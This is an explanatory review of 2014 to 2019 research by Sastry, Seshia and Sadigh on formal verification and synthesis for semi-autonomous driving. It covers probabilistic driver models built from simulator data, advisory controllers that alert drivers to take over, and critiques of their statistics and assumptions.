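# Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh on formal methods for semi-autonomous and human-aware driving, 2014 to 2019

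## The problem of proving a car safe when people share the driving

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does. Chip designers use them routinely, and engineers apply them to software and aircraft controls. Between 2014 and 2019, Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh published a series of papers extending these techniques to cars whose safety depends partly on people. Such a car is a human cyber-physical system, a software-controlled machine that also depends on a person to work correctly. Examples include a car that steers itself along a highway and expects its driver to take over where the highway ends, and a driverless car that merges in front of a human driver. Fly-by-wire aircraft and some medical devices are also human cyber-physical systems.

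Sadigh was a doctoral student of Seshia and Sastry at the University of California, Berkeley, and they co-chaired the committee for her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017). In its acknowledgments she credits Seshia with drawing her into research, and recalls that Sastry took her on after she made her pitch to him in a campus elevator in 2012. The three usually worked with other researchers. Their first driving paper has nine authors, and Sadigh did much of her later doctoral work with Anca Dragan, another Berkeley professor. Sadigh had moved to Stanford by 2019.

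Sadigh is now an associate professor of computer science and electrical engineering at Stanford, on partial leave until the end of May 2027, according to the university's profile page *Dorsa Sadigh*. Sastry holds the Thomas M. Siebel chair in computer science at Berkeley, where he was dean of engineering until 2018, according to *S. Shankar Sastry*, a profile by CITRIS, a University of California research center that he once directed. Plaksha University (2022), in India, also appointed him founding chancellor. Seshia, a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley, worked on automated proof before he worked on cars. The biography in CPS-VO's *VeHICal* credits his doctoral thesis with helping to pioneer satisfiability modulo theories, a family of methods for deciding by computer whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution.

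### What a proof about driving would deliver

A computer can check a requirement such as "the car never leaves the road" only after someone has written it in a formal language. For requirements about what happens over time, that language is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The requirement becomes "always not off the road", or G ¬off in symbols. Computer scientists call this a safety requirement because it rules out something bad. They usually pair it with a liveness requirement, that something good eventually happens, because a parked car also meets the safety requirement.

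The choice of temporal logic matters once people are involved. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014) compare two logics using the example of a distracted driver. Linear temporal logic can express "eventually a distracted driver will exit the road". That is true of some runs of almost any realistic model, but it doesn't show how likely those runs are. They chose probabilistic computation tree logic, which can express "the highest probability that a distracted driver exits the road is above 90%", and checking that property gives an informative answer.

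Formal verification takes a model M, a starting state s and a requirement φ, and determines by proof or exhaustive computation whether M, starting from s, satisfies φ. For the requirement that the car stay on the road, the result is either confirmation that it does so on every path the model permits, or a counterexample, which is a specific sequence of events that takes the car off the road. With a probabilistic model, the result is a probability that can be compared with a limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver has a 2% chance of drifting off the road in each stretch of a journey. Over ten stretches, the chance of leaving the road at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the model meets a requirement that this chance stay below 20%.

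Verification needs a finished design, whereas synthesis starts from the requirement and computes a controller that meets it by construction. Here, the controller is a rule for steering and braking that keeps the car on the road whatever the surroundings do within the limits the engineer has specified. If no such rule exists, the computation can produce a counterstrategy, which is a way for the surroundings to behave that makes any controller break the requirement. This is useful in a car with a driver because it identifies situations in which the software should not be in charge.

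Falsification instead searches for a behaviour that makes the system break its requirement, which in this example would be a specific trajectory that puts the car in the ditch. Finding such a trajectory proves the car unsafe. A search that finds none proves the car safe only if it has covered every case.

Methods that give greater certainty require more computation and more simplification. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), a survey that Sadigh co-wrote, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues rank the approaches from most to least exhaustive. Synthesis comes first and needs the crudest model of the world, followed by verification at design time, monitoring of the running system, and testing. Testing works on the most realistic systems but offers no formal guarantee. The survey concludes that engineers have to combine the methods.

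### Why a person makes the proof hard

In slides from January 2021, Seshia writes the verification question as "Does S ∥ E satisfy φ?", where S is the system, E is its environment, ∥ means that the two run together, and φ is the property to be proved. A proof therefore needs a model of everything that can affect the outcome. Engineers know S well because they built it, and the physics of a moving car is well understood. But a car's environment includes people, who are harder to model than the signals that can arrive at a chip's pins.

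In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) sort models of people by where they come from. An expert can write one from experience, data and documentation. Anything the expert can't specify is left open, and the proof must then treat the person as an opponent and hold for the worst choice she could make. This gives a strong guarantee when it succeeds, but the paper calls the approach "extremely conservative". If the driver in the next lane may do anything her car is physically capable of, no lane change is provably safe. Kress-Gazit and colleagues make a similar point about joining a highway, where the safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which on a busy road could take all day. Experts' mistakes and biases also carry over into the models they write.

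The alternative is to learn the model from recorded driving. A learned model reflects what people usually do, so the car need not plan for a neighbour who is trying to hit it. But there may be too little data, or the learning method may rest on an assumption that is false for the driver in question. In the invented example above, suppose the true chance of drifting off is 3% per stretch, where the data suggested 2%. The chance over ten stretches is then about 26%, well over the limit, even though the proof is correct for the model learned from the data.

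An over-cautious driver model is easier to catch before the car is on the road than a learned model that is wrong, which I think is an overlooked reason for caution about learned models. If the model is over-cautious, the verifier reports crashes that no real driver would cause, or the synthesis tool finds no controller at all. A wrong learned model can pass every check and still fail on the road. Sastry, Seshia and Sadigh's usual remedy was to start from a learned model and widen it, so that the proof also covers drivers close to the learned one. The guarantee then rests on an assumption about how much widening is needed.

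Data can help set that width, but only for people and conditions like those in the data. Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that no model of a "typical" human exists, and that people grow less cautious with a machine as they get used to it. A model fitted to a driver's first hours with a new system may well overestimate how careful that driver will be a year later.

### The driver inside and the drivers around

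People enter these papers in two places, and the car needs to know different things about them in each.

The person in the driver's seat shares control of the car whose safety is in question. Sadigh's examples are a lane-keeping system that brings a distracted driver back into the lane and a car that prompts its driver to take over as the highway ends. Safety depends on whether the driver is paying attention, how she steers when she is not, and how much warning she needs before a handover, the transfer of control from the automated system to her.

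People in the surrounding traffic also affect the driving. A driver in the next lane never touches the automated car's controls, but she reacts to it, and the car can use that. In Sadigh's example, the car edges partly into the next lane. An attentive driver slows down and lets it in, while a distracted one may not. Because her behaviour depends partly on what the car does, a forecast of her path that ignores the car will be wrong when both need the same space. Sadigh therefore objects to the common practice of treating people as disturbances, like moving obstacles. She writes that humans are "intelligent agents with approximately rational strategies". This model is richer, but it also assumes more, namely that every driver has aims the car can learn and pursues them fairly competently.

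Kress-Gazit and colleagues add pedestrians and cyclists as a further group. The papers below are mainly about drivers:

- In March 2014 Sadigh and colleagues built a model of individual drivers from simulator data, using a convex Markov chain (a model that moves between states at random, where each set of transition probabilities is known only to lie in a convex set), and computed how likely each driver was to leave the road.
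- In April 2014 Wenchao Li and the three published a method for synthesising a controller together with an advisory controller, the component that decides when the driver must be told to take over.
- In June 2015 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2015), in *Formal methods for semi-autonomous driving*, gave an overview of the challenges in specifying, designing and verifying human cyber-physical systems, with some first results.
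- In 2016 the three and Dragan developed an interaction-aware planner, which predicts how a human driver will respond to each of the car's possible actions and chooses accordingly.
- In 2019 Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia asked how large the error bound δ, the largest assumed difference between a driver's true reward function and the one the car has learned, can grow before the two cars collide (a reward function is a formula that scores how good a course of action is for whoever chooses it).

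Alongside the later papers, Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues including Sastry worked on a larger project, *VeHICaL*, from 2016 to 2023. The project was about designing human interfaces and controllers together, with provable guarantees, for semi-autonomous ground and air vehicles.

### People as part of the environment

In July 2016 the three also wrote a general essay on verified artificial intelligence, meaning AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements. They later expanded it into a magazine article, which uses semi-autonomous driving as its running example. The article treats human behaviour as part of environment modelling, and counts the car's own driver as part of the environment along with the traffic outside. This is mathematically convenient, because everything the engineer did not design goes into the environment model, E.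 But it obscures the fact that the driver, unlike the traffic, can take the controls away from the system, S.

The article describes a way to model people using both expert knowledge and data. Experts supply a template, which fixes the model's structure and the features it takes into account, and data gathered beforehand fill in the numbers. While it runs, the system keeps correcting the model by watching the person and interacting with her. The article adds that such models need guarantees about the accuracy of their predictions. The template is the weak point, because if the experts leave out something that matters, such as how tired the driver is, more data of the same kind will refine the numbers without correcting the omission.

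A second proposal in the article concerns people less directly. An engineer can use an algorithm to find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the requirement to hold, instead of modelling the whole environment in advance. The car then monitors those assumptions as it drives. When a person is in charge, the authors would like the assumptions to be in a form that the car can explain to her, so that she learns why it may no longer be able to guarantee the requirement.

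The authors cite two of the driving papers as evidence for the recipe, the March 2014 driver model and a 2016 paper with Dragan in which the car acts to find out what kind of driver it is facing. They use these papers to show that simulator experiments can produce models useful for verification and control. The papers support this modest claim, but neither shows that such a model holds for drivers outside the experiment. For monitoring assumptions, the authors cite the April 2014 synthesis paper and concede that it covers only simple cases.

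The 2016 essay gave human behaviour less separate attention than the article does. It had five principles, one for each of five challenges, so a single principle covered all of environment modelling. The article has three principles for that challenge, one of which concerns human behaviour. However, the 2016 essay ended with a promise to apply its principles to human cyber-physical systems, especially semi-autonomous driving, and cited the 2015 overview there. The article's conclusion has no such promise, and its reference list no longer includes the overview. The list also omits the 2019 paper on δ, which is odd because that paper is Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia's own attempt to bound how wrong a learned model of a driver can be.

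## A driver model built from data and checked by computer, 2014

A driver-assistance system that corrects its driver's steering has to predict what the driver will do next. In *Safe semi-autonomous control with enhanced driver modeling*, Vasudevan, Shia and colleagues (2012) observed that existing systems treated the driver's input as a disturbance, and so could step in only with emergency manoeuvres. They modelled the driver instead. Sadigh and colleagues used this prediction method for their 2014 driver model and turned its output into a convex Markov chain. They left for later work the question of when a car may override its driver.

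### From driving data to a Markov chain

The subjects drove four courses in CarSim, a simulator the car industry uses, while a Microsoft Kinect camera tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders. A phone app distracted them by prompting them to answer calls and texts. The sessions produced over an hour of training data, with the steering angle recorded every 30 milliseconds.

The k-means algorithm then grouped similar moments without predefined categories. It first sorted the data into 50 kinds of environment, based on the road's edges and curvature, any obstacles, and the car's distance from the lane centre over the next four seconds. It then divided each environment into three groups by the driver's posture over the previous two seconds, so that the same driver could be compared in different postures on the same kind of road. For each of the 150 clusters, the model's prediction is the set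 of steering movements the driver made over the following 1.2 seconds, about a human reaction time. A simplified model of the car's physics converts the steering into paths about 32 metres long at roughly 60 miles per hour.

An hour of driving is little data for 150 clusters. It contains 3,000 non-overlapping stretches of 1.2 seconds, or 20 per cluster on average, and fewer for each person if the hour includes several drivers. Letting the stretches overlap would increase their number but add little independent evidence.

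To build the chain, Sadigh and colleagues sorted the paths in each cluster by whether they ended in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road. The share of paths ending in each place became the probability of moving there. They linked clusters together to represent a two-lane road with a straight, a right turn, a left turn and another straight. The chain has 16 locations, of which seven are off the road and two are the finish. Each of the other seven has one state for an attentive driver and one for a distracted driver.

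Two simplifications affect what the chain can represent. In the paper's worked example, every path starts from the centre of the lane. If the same holds at each step, two successive drifts that each stop short of the edge never add up to leaving the lane. The attention labels depend only on posture. "Attentive" means both hands on the wheel and "distracted" means holding a phone or texting, so a driver daydreaming with both hands on the wheel counts as attentive.

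### How far to widen the probabilities

Suppose a cluster holds 100 paths, of which 70 stay in the lane, 20 move left and 10 leave the road. The true probability of leaving the road is probably not exactly 0.10, so the chain gives each state a convex set of possible distributions, in which any weighted average of two members is also a member.

Sadigh and colleagues used two rules to build the set. The interval rule takes an observed probability p and a "confidence level" CL, and allows any value from CL × p to (2 − CL) × p. If 10 of 100 observed paths leave the road and CL is 0.95, the allowed probability of leaving the road lies between 0.095 and 0.105. The rule ignores the amount of data, so 1,000 exits in 10,000 paths give the same interval. It also gives the narrowest intervals to the rarest events, which usually include leaving the road.

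The likelihood rule keeps every distribution that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. If a, b and c are the probabilities of staying, moving left and leaving, the log-likelihood of the invented data is 70 log a + 20 log b + 10 log c. Its maximum is −80.18, reached when the probabilities equal the observed shares. The rule keeps distributions that score at least β, a threshold somewhat below that maximum. Sadigh and colleagues set β using the chi-squared distribution, a standard tool for judging such gaps, with three degrees of freedom because there are three outcomes. At CL = 0.95, β is −80.36, and the probability of leaving the road ranges from 0.083 to 0.119 across the distributions kept.

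That range is narrow for a 95% confidence region. An ordinary region grows as the confidence level rises, because a larger set is more likely to contain the truth, but the formula in the 2014 paper shrinks the set, to a single point at CL = 1. Puggelli, Li and colleagues had used the same formula in 2013, in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, where they equate CL = 1 with having no uncertainty. Both papers cite Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) for the statistics. But in a shorter account of that work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui tell the designer to choose β so that the set reaches a desired level of confidence, which is the ordinary meaning. CL makes sense as a measure of how far the engineer trusts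 the data, but it is not the probability that the set contains the truth.

Sadigh and colleagues also used three degrees of freedom, which is one too many. Three probabilities that sum to one leave only two free to vary, and *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) gives the standard count as the number of outcomes minus one. Puggelli and colleagues also used one too many, with two for a message that either arrives or gets lost. The extra degree makes the set slightly wider, which offsets a little of the first problem. By the standard theory, the set that Sadigh and colleagues call 95% would contain the true distribution about 16% of the time.

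Later work offers a more cautious rule. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes exact binomial intervals, which narrow as data accumulate and allow every distribution where there are no data. For the invented cluster, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Probability of leaving the road |
|---|---|
| Interval rule, CL = 0.95 | 0.095 to 0.105 |
| Likelihood rule, CL = 0.95, three degrees of freedom | 0.083 to 0.119 |
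| Likelihood rule, CL = 0.95, two degrees of freedom | 0.091 to 0.110 |
| Ordinary 95% likelihood region, two degrees of freedom | 0.042 to 0.189 |
| Exact 95% binomial interval | 0.049 to 0.176 |

With 2 exits in 20 paths, closer to the amount of data in the experiment, the exact interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.32.

Another difficulty is that the model treats events that never occurred in training as impossible. Under the interval rule, an observed probability of zero stays at zero. Puggelli and colleagues also assume that a transition with zero probability in one distribution has zero probability in all of them. If a driver happened not to leave the road in some cluster, the model therefore gives no chance of leaving it there. An exact interval for no exits in 100 paths would still allow an exit probability of up to 3.6%.

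### Computing the worst case

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) attaches a probability limit to a statement about paths through the chain. The safety property in the 2014 paper is "attentive until unsafe", written attentive U unsafe. A path satisfies it if the car eventually reaches a state off the road and the driver is attentive in every state before that. A requirement such as P≤0.25 [attentive U unsafe] limits the total probability of such paths to 25%. Because the chain contains many possible distributions, the requirement holds only if the highest probability under any of them is within the limit. A requirement that something good be likely is checked against the lowest probability instead.

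The calculation gives each state a value, the worst-case probability that the car will end up off the road from there. States off the road get 1, and states from which the driver can't leave the road get 0. Any other state gets the largest weighted average of its successors' values that a distribution in its set can produce. Suppose that in the invented cluster the worst-case chance of a later exit is 0.2 from the left lane and 0.1 from the right. The observed shares then give 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21. The interval set raises this to 0.216 and the likelihood set to 0.227. An ordinary 95% region raises it to 0.288, so the car would fail the 25% limit that it meets under either rule from 2014.

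Each set contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer can't try them all. An earlier method for interval sets listed their corner points, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the chain. Puggelli and colleagues instead used convex duality, which replaces the search for a maximum with a search for the lowest upper bound on it. For these sets the lowest upper bound equals the maximum. All the bounds then fit into a single convex optimisation problem, and minimising the sum of the x values yields the worst case for every state at once. They proved that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model for all properties without a limit on the number of steps, including those in the driver paper.

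The algorithm picks the worst distribution for each state separately. This is cautious, because it allows for a driver whose steering is at the bad end of the range in every bend. But this caution can't compensate for sets of distributions that are too narrow.

### Findings for three drivers

Sadigh and colleagues checked four properties for three subjects, with and without an obstacle just before the right turn. They computed the probability of leaving the road and the separate probabilities of reaching the end without swerving, without leaving the right lane, and without braking. They did this separately for attentive and distracted driving, and plotted the range from lowest to highest probability.

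Distraction raised every subject's probability of leaving the road, though by different amounts, and so did the obstacle. The second subject often ended up in the left lane, while the other two mostly kept to the right. The first and second braked often, and the third rarely did. The lane and braking results reflect driving style more than safety, since moving left is a sensible way to pass an obstacle in the right lane.

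They also compared the uncertainty rules for one subject at a 95% confidence level. A chain with no uncertainty gave much lower probabilities of leaving the road, which they considered too optimistic. The interval rule gave much higher ones, and they preferred the likelihood rule as a compromise. Whether the likelihood rule gives a narrower range than the interval rule depends on the amount of data. For an outcome with an observed probability of 10%, it does so only above about 1,300 paths, but for an outcome at 70%, 60 paths are enough.

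### Are the predictions correct?

According to the abstract, the approach can "correctly predict quantitative information about driver behavior", and the claim is repeated in the abstract of Puggelli's dissertation, *Formal Techniques for the Verification and Optimal Control of Probabilistic Systems*. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Sadigh and colleagues report no test on data kept out of the model. They could have built the chain from three of the courses, computed a range for the probability of leaving the road on the fourth, and counted how often the driver actually left it. They did show that the results point in the expected direction, with distraction and obstacles making things worse, but a model could pass that check even if every probability were wrong by a factor of five.

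They also write that formal verification is needed to "rigorously assess the validity of the model". Verification can't do this, because formal guarantees are "only as good as the estimated model", as Puggelli and colleagues had written.

Related work at Berkeley dealt with some of these weaknesses. Driggs-Campbell, Bellegarda and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Design for Human-in-the-Loop Driving Simulations*, note that lack of realism was a major complaint from subjects, and describe a new simulator that moves on four axes. *Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes a four-axis simulator experiment in which drivers labelled their own behaviour as they drove, with separate data for training and testing. That study concerned whether a driver would brake or change lanes, so it doesn't validate the probabilities of leaving the road.

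The chain also fixes the driver's attention for the whole manoeuvre. The results therefore cover drivers who are attentive throughout or distracted throughout, but not a driver who looks up from her phone halfway round the bend. If distraction increases the risk at every location, and switching between the two states adds no risk of its own, the figure for constant distraction is an upper limit for any mixture of the two. Switching probably does add risk just after a handover, when a driver has to work out what is happening while already steering. Sadigh and colleagues named changing attention as future work.

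### Starting from a theory of cognition

Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, objected that the 2014 model left out the driver's thought process and that nobody had used it to design an assistance system. They started instead from ACT-R, a general theory of human cognition implemented in software, which includes limits such as fading memory and imprecise movement. An existing ACT-R driver model steers by a near point and a far point on the road, keeps track of other cars, and decides whether to change lanes. Eiras and colleagues modified it so that the driver is more likely to move into the left lane as the gap to the car in front shrinks, added random error to the driver's judgement of distance, and converted the result into a Markov chain that they could check with PCTL.

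This kind of model can cover situations that no subject has driven, because its probabilities come from rules about behaviour. Researchers can also add an assistance system to the model and compute the best one. The system in this work can suggest changing lanes, staying put or slowing down, and can make small corrections to steering and acceleration. A number from 0 to 1 represents how readily the driver follows suggestions.

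In one case, the driver is travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15. The model gives a 0.489 probability of a crash without assistance and 0.242 with it. The unassisted figure is more informative than the reduction, because drivers often meet slower traffic like this, with five seconds to react, and far fewer than half of them crash. This suggests that the model's parameters are badly off. Eiras and colleagues left the comparison with real driving data to future work.

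More recent work has extended the two halves of the 2014 method mostly in other directions. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) cites Eiras and colleagues for driver assistance in its section on human behaviour. It also describes a medical study with a method much like the 2014 one, in which machine learning extracts patterns of insulin-pump use from clinical data and a model checker works out their effects on patients' glucose. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) applies PCTL to a chain of driving situations and failures to find the situations where an autonomous vehicle is most likely to fail.

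Sadigh and colleagues had planned to extend their model to changing attention, and *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) comes closer to that subject. In its experiment, each participant takes one continuous simulated drive in a car with Level 3 automation, which drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. Construction zones make the task harder partway through, to shift the driver's mental state and her reliance on the automation. A chain in which attention can change from one bend to the next would need data of this kind.

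## When the car should hand control back to its driver, 2014 to 2015

In May 2013 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) defined five levels of vehicle automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 4 (full). A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions and monitors for changes that require the driver to take over. The driver must be available for occasional control, "but with sufficiently comfortable transition time". The engineering standard J3016 has six levels but treats Level 3 similarly. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) contrasts Level 3 with Level 2, where the driver must supervise the automation constantly.

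NHTSA's definition leaves open how the car should work out when to call its driver. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, drew four criteria from it:

- **Monitoring:** the car decides whether to alert the driver from what it has observed so far, not from predictions.
- **Minimally intervening:** it calls on her only when necessary. The measure is a cost that combines the chance of a failure with the burden of having to drive.
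- **Prescient:** the alert comes at least T time steps before any unsafe state, where T represents the driver's response time.
- **Conditionally correct:** the automation drives correctly until the alert, and for T − 1 steps after it.

Their design has an automatic controller, a driver and an advisory controller. The driver can take over at any time by pressing a pedal or a button, and her inputs then replace the automatic controller's.

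### From an impossible requirement to an alert

Li and colleagues write the requirement as "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the car's guarantees hold". They use a restricted temporal logic called GR(1), because synthesis from full linear temporal logic can take prohibitively long. The synthesis tool treats the problem as a game between the car and its surroundings. If the car can always win, the tool produces a fully automatic controller. Otherwise the surroundings have a counterstrategy, which the algorithm uses to decide when to alert the driver.

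The counterstrategy forms a graph in which each point is a situation and each arrow is a move by the surroundings followed by a legal reply from the car. The car can fail by reaching a dead end, where it has no legal reply, or by getting stuck in a loop, where it breaks no rule but never does something it must eventually do. In driving terms, one of the paper's examples amounts to a car that must eventually move off but may not do so while a pedestrian is crossing, so it waits for ever if pedestrians never stop coming.

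The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It merges each loop into a single point, so that every path through the graph ends in failure.
2. It removes every situation fewer than T steps from failure, because an alert there would come too late.
3. It gives each remaining arrow a weight, which represents the cost of alerting the driver at that move.
4. It finds a minimum cut, the cheapest set of arrows that blocks every path from the start to the removed region.
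5. It turns each cut arrow into an assumption of the form "in situation a, the surroundings do not do b next", and synthesises an automatic controller that meets the requirement as long as these assumptions hold.
6. It produces an advisory controller that watches the assumptions and alerts the driver when the surroundings break one.

In the paper's examples, the cut includes arrows that lead into the late situations, so removing those situations can't mean deleting the arrows too. The steps make sense if the late situations are merged into a single end point that the cut must protect.

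An arrow that leads directly to failure has a weight of 1. Any other arrow has a weight of p × ℓ / c. Here ℓ is the number of steps from the arrow's starting point to the nearest failure, c is the number of moves the counterstrategy offers there, and p is a penalty the engineer sets low enough to keep the weight below 1. Dividing by c reflects the chance of a particular move if the surroundings move at random. Multiplying by ℓ reflects the extra time the driver spends in control after an early handover.

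### Three forbidden moves

In the paper's main example, car A must follow car B without losing sight of it. The road has two lanes divided into numbered squares, even in one lane and odd in the other. A starts in square 4, directly behind B in square 6. Car C starts in square 1, in the other lane and one square behind A. A and C can move up to two squares per step, and B can move one. A can see two squares ahead unless another car is in the way.

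No controller can guarantee that A keeps B in sight. If C reaches square 5 as B reaches 8, and A is in 4 or 6, C can block A's view on the next step whatever A does. With T = 1, the algorithm produces three assumptions, all about the first move. From the starting position:

- C does not move to 5 while B moves to 8.
- C does not move to 3 while B stays in 6.
- C does not move to 5 while B stays in 6.

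If the other cars keep to these assumptions, the synthesised controller will always keep B in sight. If they break one, the driver gets an alert. But square 3 is right beside A, so A alerts its driver whenever C draws level with A and B has not moved, which happens very often in traffic.

The example can't provide a longer warning either. The theorem requires every failure point to be at least T steps from the start, but the first forbidden move can reach a failure point in a single step, so the theorem wouldn't cover the example with T = 2. The paper doesn't give the length of a step in seconds, so it is unclear how much time even T = 1 gives the driver.

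### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the algorithm produces either a fully automatic controller or a combined one that meets the four criteria. It doesn't cover what happens once the driver is in charge. Li and colleagues allow her to respond to the traffic in any way, and assume that she takes over in time. The design has no fallback for a driver who is asleep. They also leave open when the driver should give control back, though they suggest that the car could tell her once it can meet its requirement again.

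"Minimally intervening" also doesn't mean that the driver gets as few alerts as possible, because the timing of an alert depends on penalties the engineer sets. Suppose, with invented numbers and T = 1, that the surroundings have one harmful move at each of three successive positions, which are three, two and one steps from failure. With a penalty of 0.2 everywhere, the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 1, so the alert comes at the middle position, which has the lowest weight. If the engineer raises the penalty there to 0.4, its weight becomes 0.8 and the alert moves to the earliest position. Both designs count as minimally intervening. The weights also assume that the surroundings are equally likely to make any of the counterstrategy's moves. Li and colleagues say that other probabilities would work too, and real traffic data could supply them.

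The steps just after the alert pose a more technical problem. The automatic controller is supposed to drive safely for another T − 1 steps, but its guarantee holds only while the surroundings satisfy the assumptions, and the alert means that they have just broken one. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) note in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that standard synthesis lets a controller behave arbitrarily after that. GR(1) synthesis is stricter, but it too stops enforcing the car's safety rules once the surroundings break a safety assumption, the kind that the advisory controller monitors. The proof sketch counts the steps to failure along paths where the car still obeys its safety rules, but the new requirement doesn't force the car to stay on those paths. An engineer could close the gap by explicitly requiring the controller to follow those rules for T − 1 more steps. The problem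 doesn't arise in the published example, where T − 1 is zero.

Bloem and colleagues don't raise this objection themselves. They like the idea of checking real traffic against a counterstrategy because it avoids alarms when the surroundings are not hostile, but they note that asking a human for help is possible only in some settings.

### The 2015 overview and VeHICaL

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry presented their five-page overview, *Formal methods for semi-autonomous driving*, at the Design Automation Conference in San Francisco. They described what distinguishes modelling, specification, verification and synthesis for human cyber-physical systems, and offered some design principles. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2023) lists the overview among reviews of autonomous driving.

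Seshia, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Design Automation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, cover the same four subjects and refer readers to the overview for a slightly longer treatment. They recommend modeling the driver, the advisory controller and the relevant parts of the interface between them. Their specification requirements broaden the four criteria of 2014. The monitoring criterion now covers the quality of the car's sensors, and prescience covers switches of control in both directions. They want verification to produce numbers, because a yes-or-no answer can hide the size of a risk, and to allow for errors in models learned from data. They also want synthesis to produce the automatic and advisory controllers together, taking the interface into account. The 2014 method is only a start by these standards, since it gives a yes-or-no guarantee and represents the driver's abilities only through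 T.

The VeHICaL project took up the same programme in 2016. In its abstract on CPS-VO, the project promised quantitative requirements on the logic for switching or sharing control. Slides from its annual meeting in 2018 still listed effective sharing of control among the major unsolved problems. They also describe a study, co-authored by Sastry, of when people supervising obstacle-avoiding robots choose to step in. The researchers concluded that the idea of a safe region, perhaps a cautious one, may well explain people's reasoning.

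### Whether the car may overrule its driver

Li and colleagues give the driver final authority because they considered it unsafe for the automatic controller to override her, "especially since it is hard to fully model the environment". They were objecting to the 2012 design by Vasudevan and colleagues, which takes control from the driver when it measures a high enough threat.

Other projects allow overrides. CPS-VO's *Formal Design of Semi-autonomous Cyber-Physical Transportation Systems* describes driver assistance that both warns and overrides the driver. Its designers want to set how often it does so according to drivers' expectations, regulations and safety standards. In CPS-VO's *Provably Safe Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems with Humans-in-the-Loop*, the car's degree of autonomy changes continuously with the uncertainty about the driver and the scene, so control never switches all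 at once.

The objection to overriding the driver is strongest when she is watching the road, because she may see something the car's model leaves out. It is weaker just after a Level 3 alert, when she may have been reading a moment earlier. The advisory controller also depends on a model of the environment, and the driver gets no alert if that model omits a hazard. Li and Seshia seem to have softened their objection by 2017. Their article with Hu and Zhu describes the 2012 design as the counterpart of a handover and doesn't repeat the objection. It reports that in simulator tests the design prevented accidents better than a controller that treated the driver as a disturbance, and took control no more often than necessary.

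Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, offer an alternative to a handover. They also start from a game that the machine can't win, but they tell the person which actions to avoid. A pedestrian, for example, would be told not to cross when a car is close, which restricts her much less than a rule never to cross. If she ignores the advice, the system looks for new advice that still keeps everyone safe. Sadigh's dissertation adds the option of changing the requirement. When no controller can meet it, her method diagnoses why, transfers control to the driver and suggests repairs.

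In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) write that a car about to leave the conditions it can handle can either call on a person, in the car or at a remote station, or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre that protects everyone but may end the journey. They also suggest that a fallback controller could break a lesser rule to satisfy a critical one, for example by parking in a no-parking zone. With such a manoeuvre, safety no longer depends on the driver responding, which was the largest weakness of the 2014 design.

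### How long drivers take

Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, from a 1982 report on how people who were already driving reacted to road stimuli. A driver taking over from automation also has to look up, find the controls and understand the traffic. Seshia and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which drivers usually needed 5 to 8 seconds to take over safely and comfortably, which is closer to what NHTSA's definition requires. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers about 67 metres in 2.5 seconds and 215 metres in 8 seconds.

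With steps of one second, T would have to rise from 3 to 8, and far more of the alerts would be unnecessary. Suppose a failure needs T further harmful moves after the alert, and each has an even chance of happening. A failure would then follow one alert in eight when T is 3, but only one in 256 when T is 8. A driver who gets 255 needless alerts for each real one will probably learn to ignore them, and her response time will then be longer than the T used in the proof.

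Seshia and colleagues report that Google's self-driving cars had 272 failures between September 2014 and November 2015 in which the driver had to take control immediately, without warning. The 2014 method helps only with dangers included in its model of the surroundings, so it would not prevent a handover caused by, say, a sudden software fault.

In June 2020 the United Nations adopted a regulation on automated lane keeping at up to 60 kilometres per hour, which covers what the car does when its driver doesn't respond. According to Calinescu and colleagues, the car must check that the driver is in her seat and attentive, and must ask her to take over early enough for an attentive driver to do so safely. If she doesn't respond, it carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It may also slow down to give her more time. The manoeuvre can be dangerous, since it can mean stopping in a motorway lane,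 and Calinescu and colleagues regard it as a last resort.

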